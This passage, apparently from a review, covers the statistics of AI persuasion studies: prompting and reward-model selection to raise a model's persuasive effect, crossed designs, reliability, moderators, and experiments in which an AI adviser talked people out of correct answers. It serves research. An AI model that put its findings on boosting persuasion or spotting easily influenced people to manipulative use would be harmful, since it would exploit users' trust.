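*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If researchers do it badly, they measure the quality of their prompt and mistake it for a limit of the model. The *Levers* trials found that the information prompt raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 pp, and Hackenburg and colleagues then used that strategy for every model in their opinion experiments. The same prompt doesn't suit every model, though. These are the results from the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in percentage points of people who changed sides:

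| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the basic prompt and last with the information prompt. Claude leads the overall ranking only because that ranking averages the results from both prompts. Claude and GPT-5 are level when each is judged by its better prompt, which is the one someone trying to persuade voters would use.

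These estimates have wide margins of error, and picking the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate a model's persuasive ability. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment (12.7 instead of 17.1), so the drop is probably not due to chance. The expert comparison included two OpenAI models, and its AI average might have been higher if those models had received other instructions.

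Besides prompting, researchers can elicit more of a model's persuasive ability by selecting among its replies. In the *Levers* trials, a reward model did this for Llama 3.1 8B and raised its effect by 3 pp. The reward model only picked from replies that Llama had already written, so the small model was already capable of this extra persuasion. *Levers* also used past results to pick out the 500 conversations most likely to persuade, across all its models and methods. Their average effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for a typical condition.

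A measured score is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do. Human scores are also lower limits, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues spent so much on bonuses, practice and coaching for the human persuaders before concluding that the models were more persuasive.

### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, with 17,422 participants, found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Seven of its twelve estimates come from single messages, and many involve models as old as GPT-3, so the contrast between this result and the later expert comparison does not show that AI has since overtaken humans.

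When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, these factors explained most of the variation between the studies, but none made a significant difference on its own. In the combined analysis, single messages did 0.49 standard deviations worse than conversations, political topics did 0.22 worse than health topics, and GPT-3 models did 0.22 better than GPT-4 models.

The last result is hard to believe, and the mix of studies could have produced it. All the GPT-3 estimates come from single messages and all the Claude estimates from conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health. No two estimates differ only in format. The analysis therefore had to estimate the effect of topic from other models before it could estimate the effect of format, so an error in one estimate carries over into the rest.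 Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined model may fit noise.

Results vary even when one team uses similar methods. AIhub reports that in election experiments by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters about 10 points. The elections, candidates and voters all differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the chatbots.

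Some studies measure how well a model debates. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model took part in formal debates against human experts and won 51.2% of them, ranking sixth of 21 debaters. Five raters judged who had argued better in each debate, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a conversation moved the person in it. The 51.2% win rate therefore isn't necessarily a weaker result than beating world champions by several points. A model could be an average debater and still be the most persuasive partner in a private conversation.

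Identical scores can also be misleading when they measure different things. Grok 4 scored 11.8 points in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the newer GPT-4o scored 11.8 in the *Levers* trials. The first figure is the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, among Americans who initially opposed that side. The second is the average movement on a 100-point scale among British people of all opinions.

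Researchers could make such scores easier to compare by including the same reference model, with the same instructions, in every study. Each study would then measure a new model's lead over the reference by testing both on participants from the same pool. The reference would have to be an open model that anyone can keep running, because companies withdraw old models. Even then, leads from different studies would be comparable only if a change of audience affected both models' scores equally.

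## How can the model's share of an effect be separated from the person's?

Suppose a participant's rating rises 7 points after a chat with an AI model. The model may have argued well, the participant may change their mind easily, or the topic may be one on which few people hold firm views. A simple statistical model gives each of these possibilities its own term:

$$\text{change} = m + a + s + o + c + \text{noise}$$

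Here *m* is the average change across all persuaders, people and topics, including any drift that would have happened without persuasion. The next four terms are deviations from that average. The persuader's ability is *a*, the person's susceptibility is *s*, the topic's openness to change is *o*, and *c* is how well this persuader suits this person. Noise covers everything else, such as a careless click. The 7 points might break down like this:

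$$10 + 2 - 4 + 3 + 1 - 5 = 7$$

Researchers see only the 7. To estimate the other numbers, they need further conversations that pair the same persuader with other people and the same person with other persuaders.

These terms split up the differences between conversations, not the average effect. It takes both a persuader and a person to produce the 10-point average, so those points can't be divided between them. If all the persuaders in a study are equally good, every *a* is zero, even though each moves people by 10 points on average. The elite debaters came close to this, with a clear average effect but an estimated spread of zero among them.

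### Crossing persuaders with people

In a *crossed* design, each persuader meets many people and each person meets several persuaders. The changes below are invented and contain no noise, and all the topics are equally open to change.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 14 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Persuader B | 18 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Model B moves people 2 points more than model A on average, and Ana moves 8 points more than Ben. If ability and susceptibility added up, Chloe's average (9) plus B's average (12) minus the overall average (11) would give the effect of B on Chloe, which is 10 points. She moves 8, so B influences her slightly less than the averages predict.

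Suppose that Ana had met only B and Ben only A. Ana would have moved 18 points and Ben 6. Of the 12-point gap, 8 points come from the difference between the people, 2 from the difference between the persuaders and 2 from how well they suit each other, but nobody could work out this split from the two numbers alone. Randomly assigning many people to A or B would let us estimate how much more persuasive one is than the other on average, but not how easily Ana herself is persuaded.

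Each of a person's conversations should be about a different topic, because a conversation about rail fares can change the opinion they would bring to a second one on the same topic. Researchers therefore also have to randomise which topic goes with which persuader, and in what order. Not every combination has to occur, as long as there is enough overlap.

Some designs cross only some of the factors. *DeliberationBench* (2026) crossed six models with twelve topics and two kinds of conversation, a policy discussion and a chat about travel. This design can separate the effects of the models from those of the topics, but it can't separate a participant's susceptibility from noise because each participant was assigned only one topic.

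### The regression in the expert comparison

The three opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were partly crossed. The 4,055 participants had 16,088 conversations, about four each, on different issues within each experiment. The team analysed them with this regression, written in the notation of the statistical software R:

`post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

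The regression predicts the final rating (`post`) from the following terms:

- `pre` is the rating before the conversation.
- `issue` gives each of the ten policy proposals its own average.
- `group` is the type of conversation, such as AI, elite debater or unrelated chat. The headline effects come from this term.
- `attempt` counts the participant's earlier conversations, in case people answer differently with practice.
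- `(1 | persuader)` and `(1 | persuadee)` are *random effects*, which give each persuader and each participant their own deviation from the average.

A random effect treats the deviations as a sample from a bell curve and estimates its width. The persuaders' deviations, pooled across the human groups, had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

The participant term looks like a measure of susceptibility, but it isn't one. It captures a shift that is common to all of a person's conversations, including the unrelated chats. These two invented participants differ from the average participant as follows:

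| | After unrelated chats | After persuasive chats |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 5 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Priya | No difference | 5 points higher |

Omar simply gives high ratings the second time he answers, while Priya is more susceptible than average. The term fits Omar perfectly, but it would also give Priya a positive value, close to his if nearly all her chats were persuasive. The persuaders in these experiments always argued for the proposal, so people who tend to agree with any statement could look easily persuaded.

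To tell Omar from Priya, the regression needs a *random slope*, which lets the effect of persuasion differ between people. Its last term would become `(1 + persuasion | persuadee)`, where `persuasion` is 1 for a persuasive chat and 0 for an unrelated one. In *Causal processes in psychology are heterogeneous*, Bolger, Zee and colleagues recommend examining effects person by person in this way when the same people experience both conditions.

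The expert comparison has limited data for separating the model's share from the person's. In its first two experiments, only 1,547 of 13,644 conversations (11%) were unrelated chats. If each conversation was an independent draw, a person with four conversations had a 38% chance of having at least one unrelated chat. The fourth experiment, on donations, had one conversation per person, so its regression has no participant term.

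Leaving out the slope can also make an average effect look more certain than it is. *The Importance of Random Slopes in Mixed Models for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* uses simulations to show that this can produce very strong evidence for an average effect that doesn't exist. The danger is greatest when a few people each answer many times. If susceptibility varies by 5 points across 4,055 participants, the missing uncertainty is only about 5/√4,055, or 0.08 points. The regression is therefore adequate for comparing types of persuader, as Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to do, but not for scoring participants.

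### How many conversations does an individual score need?

Suppose that susceptibility has a standard deviation of 5 points across people, while the noise in a single conversation has a standard deviation of 20. The *reliability* of a person's average over *k* conversations is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 20^2/k} = \frac{25}{25 + 400/k}$$

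| Conversations per person | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.80 |

A single conversation is almost useless for measuring a person's susceptibility. If someone moves 30 points more than average in one chat, the best estimate is that they are about 0.06 × 30, or 1.8 points, more susceptible than average. The other 28 points are probably noise. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*.

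Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that people differ only in susceptibility and not in Omar's way. To remove each person's general tendency, researchers can subtract their average after unrelated chats from their average after persuasive ones, but both averages are noisy. Eight chats of each kind give a reliability of only

$$\frac{25}{25 + 400/8 + 400/8} = 0.20$$

Reaching 0.5 this way takes 32 chats of each kind.

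Rankings without shrinkage can mislead badly. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) examines estimates for 92 Texas teacher-training programmes. The best and worst programmes appeared to raise or lower pupils' reading scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. But three-quarters of the variance between the estimates was error, and the true effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. Seven programmes differed significantly from the average before correction for the number of tests. After correction none did, though one came close. Ranking an experiment's participants by estimated persuadability, without shrinkage, would mislead in the same way.

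Finding out how much people differ in general takes far less data. In the invented example, two persuasive chats with the same person produce changes that correlate at 0.06. A study with 80% power to detect that correlation needs about (2.8/0.059)² ≈ 2,300 people with two chats each. The study would still need some unrelated chats to rule out general tendencies like Omar's.

The result would be a distribution of effects. If it is bell-shaped, with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, about 95% of people would have a true effect between 0 and 20 points. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026) warn in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity* that such ranges are too narrow when researchers ignore uncertainty in the standard deviation. If the standard deviation could be as high as 8, the range could run from −6 to 26, which would include people who move away from the persuader's position.

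### Arguments as exam questions

Education researchers have a similar problem, because a pupil's mark depends on both the pupil and the exam. *Item response theory* estimates both at once. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that pupil *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$P = \sigma(\alpha_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where α is the pupil's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, replaced pupils with audience members and questions with arguments. A correct answer then becomes a successful attempt at persuasion. Each person has to encounter several arguments, and each argument has to reach several people.

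Their smallest dataset has 975 *New York Times* editorials. Six people from a pool of 24 reviewed each one and said whether it had challenged their view, reinforced it or had no effect. A Rasch model that used the editorials' wording was 75% accurate at predicting whether a reader would report an effect, compared with 66% for a baseline that used only each reader's usual rate of reporting one.

That baseline was weak because it drew its predictions at random. For a reader affected by 80% of editorials, randomly predicting an effect for 80% of them is right 68% of the time, while always predicting an effect is right 80% of the time. If the readers had similar rates, a baseline that always predicted each reader's more common response would have reached about 78%. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the wording improved the predictions.

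For larger datasets, Kornilova and colleagues used a two-parameter model:

$$P = \sigma(\alpha_i \varphi_j - \beta_j)$$

The new term, φ, is the argument's *polarity*. It lets an argument attract some people and repel others, but it also changes the meaning of α. If two arguments have polarities of 1 and −1, and both have β = 0, a person with α = 1 has a 73% chance of accepting the first and a 27% chance of accepting the second. For a person with α = −1, the chances are reversed. Both people accept half the arguments on average, so they are equally easy to persuade overall, and α shows only which side they lean towards.

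In the study's 6,320 online debates, α seems to have captured political leaning, since it clearly separated liberals from conservatives. It is useful to recover leanings that nobody reported, but such a score does not measure susceptibility. The data also came from existing debates and email campaigns, not from random assignment. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive an organisation's emails may already share its preferences, which mixes the audience's contribution with the sender's.

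### Persuader and participant as a pair

The *social relations model* is a tool for studying how people perceive or treat one another. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) includes persuasion among the behaviours the model can describe. The model divides each measurement into one person's general tendency, the other person's general tendency, and a *relationship effect* specific to the pair. In a persuasion trial, these are the participant's susceptibility, the persuader's ability and the match between them. A block design, in which every member of one group meets every member of another, is suitable for such a trial.

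If each pair meets only once, researchers can't separate the relationship effect from noise. Chloe's poor result with persuader B could reflect a lasting mismatch or a bad day. Back and Kenny therefore require at least two observations per pair. In a persuasion trial, B would have to talk to Chloe again about another topic, and her poor result would count as a mismatch only if it recurred. If a model adapts its arguments to each user, part of the benefit of adapting may also appear as a relationship effect.

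Even the general tendencies need correcting for noise. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example in which six people rate one another. The raters' estimated tendencies have a variance of 1.77, but 0.47 of this comes from particular pairings and error, which leaves 1.31. With the same people in groups of four, the uncorrected variance rises to 2.11, but the corrected variance stays at 1.31. When the true variance is close to zero, the correction can produce a negative number, which researchers usually report as zero, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that people have the same tendencies.

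Researchers have struggled to find stable matches between treatments and people. Von Hippel and Schuetze recount that in 1957 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach urged his colleagues to discover which treatments suit which people. By 1975, he reported that successive studies of the same treatment kept producing different interactions.

### Would the score hold on other topics?

Cronbach and his colleagues also developed *generalizability theory*, a way to divide noise into its sources and calculate how well a score would hold under other conditions. Suppose that 100 of the 400 units of noise variance in the reliability example come from how individual people react to particular topics. Priya, for example, may resist arguments about taxation but not about transport. The other 300 units come from influences that change with every conversation.

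Sixteen conversations on sixteen topics average out both kinds of noise. If all sixteen were about closely related tax proposals, Priya's attitude to taxation would affect every one of them:

$$\frac{25}{25 + 100/16 + 300/16} = 0.50 \qquad \frac{25}{25 + 100 + 300/16} = 0.17$$

Even an unlimited number of conversations about taxation could not raise the reliability above 25/125, or 0.2. If researchers want to know how susceptible people are in general, adding topics helps more than adding conversations on the same topic. If they care only about taxation, Priya's reaction to it is part of what they want to measure.

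The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that language researchers were treating the particular words in their experiments as if no others existed. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that the mistake was still widespread and recommended regressions with random effects for both participants and materials. The same reasoning applies to the persuaders in an experiment.

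Imagine two AI models that are equally persuasive on average, although the difference between them varies by topic with a standard deviation of 3 points. A trial uses four topics, so one model will lead by chance, typically by about 3/√4 = 1.5 points. An analysis that ignores the sampling of topics will often call this lead significant, and more participants make the problem worse:

| Standard error from sampling participants | Chance of a false "significant" lead |
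|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 17% |
| 0.5 points | 54% |
| 0.1 points | 90% |

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that this error rate can approach 100%. It adds that materials can count as a random effect without being a strictly random sample, as long as the researchers could have chosen others.

Hackenburg and colleagues treated their ten issues as fixed, so their intervals strictly apply only to those issues. The AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across them. Ten values with that range have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, some of which is noise. Allowing for this variation between issues would widen the interval for the 4.6-point lead over elite debaters from 3.1–6.1 to roughly 2.6–6.6, which is still above zero. The debaters had also picked issues they expected to argue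 well, so a different set might have favoured the AI more.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

Whether ability and susceptibility add up depends on the scale. Many analyses of yes-or-no outcomes use *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Suppose that a chat adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds of supporting a policy:

| Chance of support before | Chance of support after | Gain |
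|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points |

In log-odds, both people are equally susceptible. In percentage points, the undecided person is more susceptible by a third.

The ranking of two groups by effect size can even reverse when the scale changes. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* uses simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 versus 3.4) but larger for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 versus 0.59).

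The choice of scale also affects whether a model seems to suit some people better than others. Suppose model A adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds and model B adds 1. B's lead over A is then 11 percentage points among people who start at 50%, but only 4.5 among people who start at 5%. Both scales are valid, but B seems to suit undecided people particularly well only when effects are measured in percentage points, because its lead in log-odds is the same for everyone.

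Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing the scale to fit the decision and reporting several when more than one is defensible. A campaign that wants votes should use percentage points, because each extra supporter counts equally. Some findings hold on any scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. For example, if one model persuades more undecided people, another persuades more committed ones, and both start with similar audiences, no such scale will make the same model best with both groups.

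### Can the spread of answers reveal individual differences?

Most trials give each person only one conversation, which rules out random slopes, but the spread of ratings may still show whether the effect differs between people. If persuasion moved everyone by the same amount, the persuaded group's ratings would be higher than the control group's but equally spread out. Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection*, prove that unequal variances mean the effect differs between people. Comparing variances works even when nobody has measured the traits that cause the difference.

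It needs very large samples, though. If changes in the control group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and an unrelated difference in susceptibility adds its own standard deviation of 5, the persuaded group's changes have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} \approx 20.6$$

Detecting this 3% increase with 80% power takes about 8,500 people in each group, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The total is about 17,000 people with one conversation each, compared with about 2,300 people in the study with two persuasive conversations per person.

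Equal variances, on the other hand, don't show that everyone responded alike. Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, derives the possible range. If σ is the standard deviation of changes in the control group and ν is the persuaded group's standard deviation divided by σ, then

$$|1 - \nu| \;\le\; \frac{\text{standard deviation of individual effects}}{\sigma} \;\le\; 1 + \nu$$

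With σ = 20 and ν = 1, the individual effects could have a standard deviation anywhere from 0 to 40 points. The same average effect and spread of outcomes could therefore occur whether people respond identically or very differently.

Boileau and colleagues expect differences to cancel out like this only in contrived cases, but the limits of a rating scale make it plausible in persuasion. Suppose that ratings without persuasion average 50 with a standard deviation of 25. A chat moves everyone a fifth of the way towards 100, so people at the bottom gain most and the standard deviation shrinks to 20. People also differ in susceptibility by 15 points, regardless of where they would otherwise have ended up, which widens it again:

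$$\sqrt{20^2 + 15^2} = 25$$

The test finds nothing, although individual effects have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

Researchers can also make the opposite error of claiming that people respond differently without good evidence, as has happened in medicine. Volkmann lists several studies that compared variances to see whether antidepressants help some patients more than others. According to von Hippel and Schuetze, one article that claimed to find such differences was retracted, and a reanalysis showed no clear evidence of them.

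Even a real difference in variance may come from differences in the treatment rather than in the participants. Von Hippel and Schuetze distinguish between people who respond differently to the same treatment and people who receive different treatments. An AI model writes new text in every conversation, so its arguments may be better in some conversations than in others. Giving everyone the same message would remove this source of variation, but participants would no longer be having a conversation with the model.

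## Who is more easily influenced, and can it be predicted?

Comparing the spread of ratings can show that people respond differently, but not who responds more. To predict that, researchers need a characteristic they can measure before the conversation, such as intelligence, trust in AI or a score on a questionnaire. Psychologists have looked for such characteristics for decades, but the links they found were often weak or inconsistent.

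### Taking in a message and yielding to it

The psychologist William McGuire proposed an explanation for this in *Personality and Susceptibility to Social Influence* (1968). A message influences someone only if the person takes it in (*reception*) and then accepts it (*yielding*). The same trait can raise one and lower the other. More intelligent people may follow a complicated argument more often, for example, but also find more faults in it. In its simplest form, the account multiplies two probabilities:

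$$P(\text{influence}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding after reception})$$

In this invented example, everyone hears either a complicated argument or a simple one that 90% of each group takes in.

| Intelligence | Take in the complicated argument | Yield after taking it in | Influenced by the complicated argument | Influenced by the simple argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 90% | 27% | 81% |
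| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% | 54% |
| High | 90% | 30% | 27% | 27% |

The complicated argument influences the middle-intelligence group most. If the groups are equally large, the correlation between intelligence and influence is zero, even though intelligence matters a good deal. The simple argument influences the low-intelligence group most, so two sound studies of the same trait could reach different conclusions because they used different messages. A chatbot can rephrase a point until the user understands it, which may make its arguments more like the simple one.

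The meta-analysis *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) found that people with moderate self-esteem were influenced most, as predicted, and that more intelligent people were influenced less. McGuire's account can explain both patterns, but with two adjustable probabilities it can explain almost any result after the fact, unless researchers measure reception separately, for instance by asking people what the message said.

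### What a susceptibility questionnaire measures

*We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) introduced StP-II (Susceptibility to Persuasion II), a 54-item questionnaire developed mainly to study who falls for fraud. Some of its ten subscales concern relations with others, such as openness to social influence. Others cover self-control, attitudes to advertising, willingness to take risks, and *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

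The team started with more than 130 items from existing questionnaires and used answers from 779 online workers to choose the final 54. It then checked how consistently people answered related items. On the usual measure of this, which has a maximum of 1, the full questionnaire scored about 0.95 in the first sample and 0.81 in a second.

The second sample was 6,609 people who answered an invitation on the BBC Future website. They reported which of ten kinds of scam they had come across in the past three years, how believable each seemed, and whether they had responded or lost anything. About 42% had responded to at least one, and 22% had lost something. People with higher StP-II scores found the scams more believable, but the correlation was only 0.25. The total score explained about 2% of the variation in who had responded and 1% of the variation in who had lost something. Modic and colleagues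 acknowledge that these links are modest and many other factors affect who falls for a scam.

Nobody in either study tried to persuade the respondents, so the validation compares one self-report with another. People who never realised that a scam had fooled them would report no loss. Careful people who had received hundreds of scam emails might report responding to more of them than gullible people who had received two. Respondents also described their experiences with fraud just before they filled in StP-II, and remembering a loss may have changed how they described their self-control. To test whether the questionnaire predicts influence, researchers would need to give it to people and also try to change their minds.

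### Taking advice from a chatbot that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record, the first three of which included StP-II. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic, probability and general facts (for example, whether a full bathtub overflows when the ice floating in it melts) and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

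The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The main outcome was the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation.

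The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students, and the fifth question was one on which they had little confidence. The third had 420 students and randomised the feedback. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of a correct answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that stated the adviser's answer. The fourth recruited 386 American adults, some of whom played the adviser, and compared these human advisers with OpenAI's GPT-5. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5.

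| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

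People who received feedback relied less on an AI adviser with a poor record, but the record made no detectable difference among people who received none. The third experiment is the better evidence for this because feedback was assigned at random. Its conversation groups without feedback had only 97 people in total, so the 10-point gap in favour of the always-wrong adviser is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 30 points in that adviser's favour to 10 points against it, which still rules out an effect close to the 46-point advantage that a good record gave the AI when people received feedback.

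The high figures in the first two experiments partly reflect how unsure people were. The researchers estimate that someone with 21% confidence in an answer would switch by chance about 40% of the time. In the third experiment, where people began with about 95% confidence, they would switch by chance only about 3% of the time.

Participants mostly trusted the AI from the start and lost trust when they saw it fail. In the fourth experiment, before the AI had any record, it won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant. An AI adviser that had been right four times won 90%, but the increase was not significant. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, perhaps because they often couldn't explain why the answer was correct.

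People did not always act on their opinion of the adviser. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer in the last conversation. In the second, people with the always-right adviser noticed that it made fewer errors, yet they were no more likely to follow it. If people can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice, how sceptical they say they are in general may not predict much either.

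### Does StP-II predict who followed the advice?

Within the individual experiments, StP-II scores had only a weak and inconsistent link with persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first three, each standard deviation on the questionnaire went with a 3.9-percentage-point higher chance that the adviser succeeded. They attribute the inconsistency to small samples, because the estimates were positive and similar in all three experiments. A rough calculation supports this. The pooled estimate lies 2.79 standard errors from zero and draws on about 671 people. If the true link were exactly that strong, an experiment with 123 people would on average produce an estimate only

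$$2.79 \times \sqrt{\frac{123}{671}} \approx 1.2$$

standard errors from zero, and would find a significant link about 22% of the time. The third experiment, with 420 people, would find one about 60% of the time. It was in fact the only one of the three with a clearly positive result.

A link of this size, a correlation of about 0.08, is of little use for predicting what one person will do. If the adviser succeeds with 65% of people with an average score, it succeeds with about 69% of those one standard deviation above average and 61% of those one below, so the best guess for anyone in these groups is that they will give in.

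The questionnaire may still measure susceptibility better than this suggests, because the outcome of one conversation is mostly noise. If the reliability were 0.06, as in the earlier invented example, a correlation of 0.08 with a single outcome would imply a correlation of 0.08/√0.06, or about 0.3, with true susceptibility. However, participants filled in StP-II after the conversations, and those who had just learned that they had believed four falsehoods may have described themselves differently as a result.

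Need for cognition accounted for most of the link. The adviser's success rate was 3.9 points lower for each additional standard deviation in people's scores on it. It was the only one of the ten subscales to pass a correction for multiple tests, though only for changes in confidence; it narrowly missed for changes of answer. In McGuire's terms, people who enjoy thinking may take in more of a complicated argument but yield to it less, and here the second tendency seems to have been stronger. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more of those questions correctly at first, but were no harder to talk out of their answers.

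Confidence in the particular answer was a much better predictor. More confident people were harder to influence, especially when their initial answer was correct. Among people who started with the correct answer, the AI's estimated success rate was 82% for those who were 50% confident and 60% for those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range.

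Strong beliefs don't always make people more resistant. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed true and false written claims to 5,121 people in five European countries and varied the rhetoric. Contrary to the team's expectations, people with extreme beliefs about climate change responded more strongly to the rhetoric. But rhetoric lowered agreement overall, mainly with true claims, so people who respond strongly to a technique may be reacting against it.

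### Similar effects across groups

Several large studies have found that most traits barely affect how much a person is persuaded. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that people who disagree about politics tend to change their views in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information.

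These findings don't establish whether some groups are more easily influenced by AI conversations. The advertisements moved a candidate's rating by an average of only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so differences between groups could hardly have been large unless some groups moved in the opposite direction. Groups could differ more in their response to a chat that moves people 10 points on average.

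Aldahoul and colleagues looked for such differences in their experiment on policy opinions, and registered six possible moderators before collecting the data. Five were trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, and the range of news sources people followed. The sixth was whether the model argued against the person's own party. The team tested each moderator in chats with instructed models, in chats with uninstructed models, and in both together, for 18 tests in total.

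None of the first five made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, people with more interest in politics seemed easier to influence when the model was uninstructed but harder when it was instructed. Belief in neutrality showed the reverse pattern. Aldahoul and colleagues treat both results as noise, which is sensible because each effect changed direction with the model's instructions and neither was significant after correction.

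The study's null results rule out only strong moderators. Judging by the published estimates, the study could reliably detect a trait's influence in the instructed chats only if each standard deviation of the trait changed the effect by about 30%, measured in log-odds. The effect would then differ between people one standard deviation above the average and people one standard deviation below it by about 60% of its typical size.

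Models influenced people about 6 percentage points less when they argued against the person's party. This result survived correction only in the combined data. The team had predicted no difference, and its pilot result was in the opposite direction, so it wants to see the finding repeated before treating it as established.

Aldahoul and colleagues measured a different outcome from the studies in which initial opponents moved most, so this finding need not contradict theirs. Those studies mostly used 0-to-100 scales, on which opponents have the most room to move. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether people ended up supporting or opposing the proposal, so a firm opponent who softened still counted as an opponent.

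### How studies miss real moderators and find false ones

Moderators are harder to detect than average effects. Suppose a trial splits its participants into two equal halves, such as people who trust AI and people who don't. The effect in each half rests on half the data, and the difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain still. Altogether, its standard error is twice that of the overall effect. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes

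$$2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$$

times as many people. A trial that needs 121 people per group to detect an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations would need about 1,940 per group to detect a difference of 0.18 between the halves.

The opposite danger comes from testing many traits. If none of StP-II's ten subscales had any connection with persuasion, and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear significant 40% of the time:

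$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Correcting for multiple tests reduces this risk but makes real moderators even harder to find. Registering a few predictions in advance works better because fewer tests need correction. A second sample is another safeguard. Aldahoul and colleagues kept their pilot data out of the main analysis, which made the reversal of the party result easy to see.

The ends of a rating scale can create a false difference in susceptibility between groups or hide a real one. Suppose that people who trust AI start at 85 out of 100 and people who distrust it start at 50. If an argument would move everyone 20 points, the trusting group can rise only 15, and distrust will appear to make people more susceptible. If the argument would move trusting people 30 points and distrustful people 15, both groups will rise 15 and the real difference will be hidden. Adding participants fixes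 neither error. Researchers can avoid both by choosing topics on which the groups start at similar points, or by having the chatbot argue in both directions.

Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser won over about 89% of people. Slightly and extremely susceptible people therefore nearly all got the same result, which left StP-II little variation to predict.

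### The same person in a different situation

All these studies look for stable personal characteristics, but susceptibility also varies with circumstances. *Train Yourself as an LLM* describes a trial in which 274 people either did the exercise on how language models learn or watched a video on the history of AI. They then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel.

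The exercise cut the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%, which would reduce a 50% success rate to about 37%. The interval for this estimate runs from a 66% reduction to almost no reduction. Education, prior trust in AI, and experience and expertise with AI did not predict who gave in. But the odds of success were 85% lower when the chatbot asked for money without giving a reason than when it asked for a charity donation.

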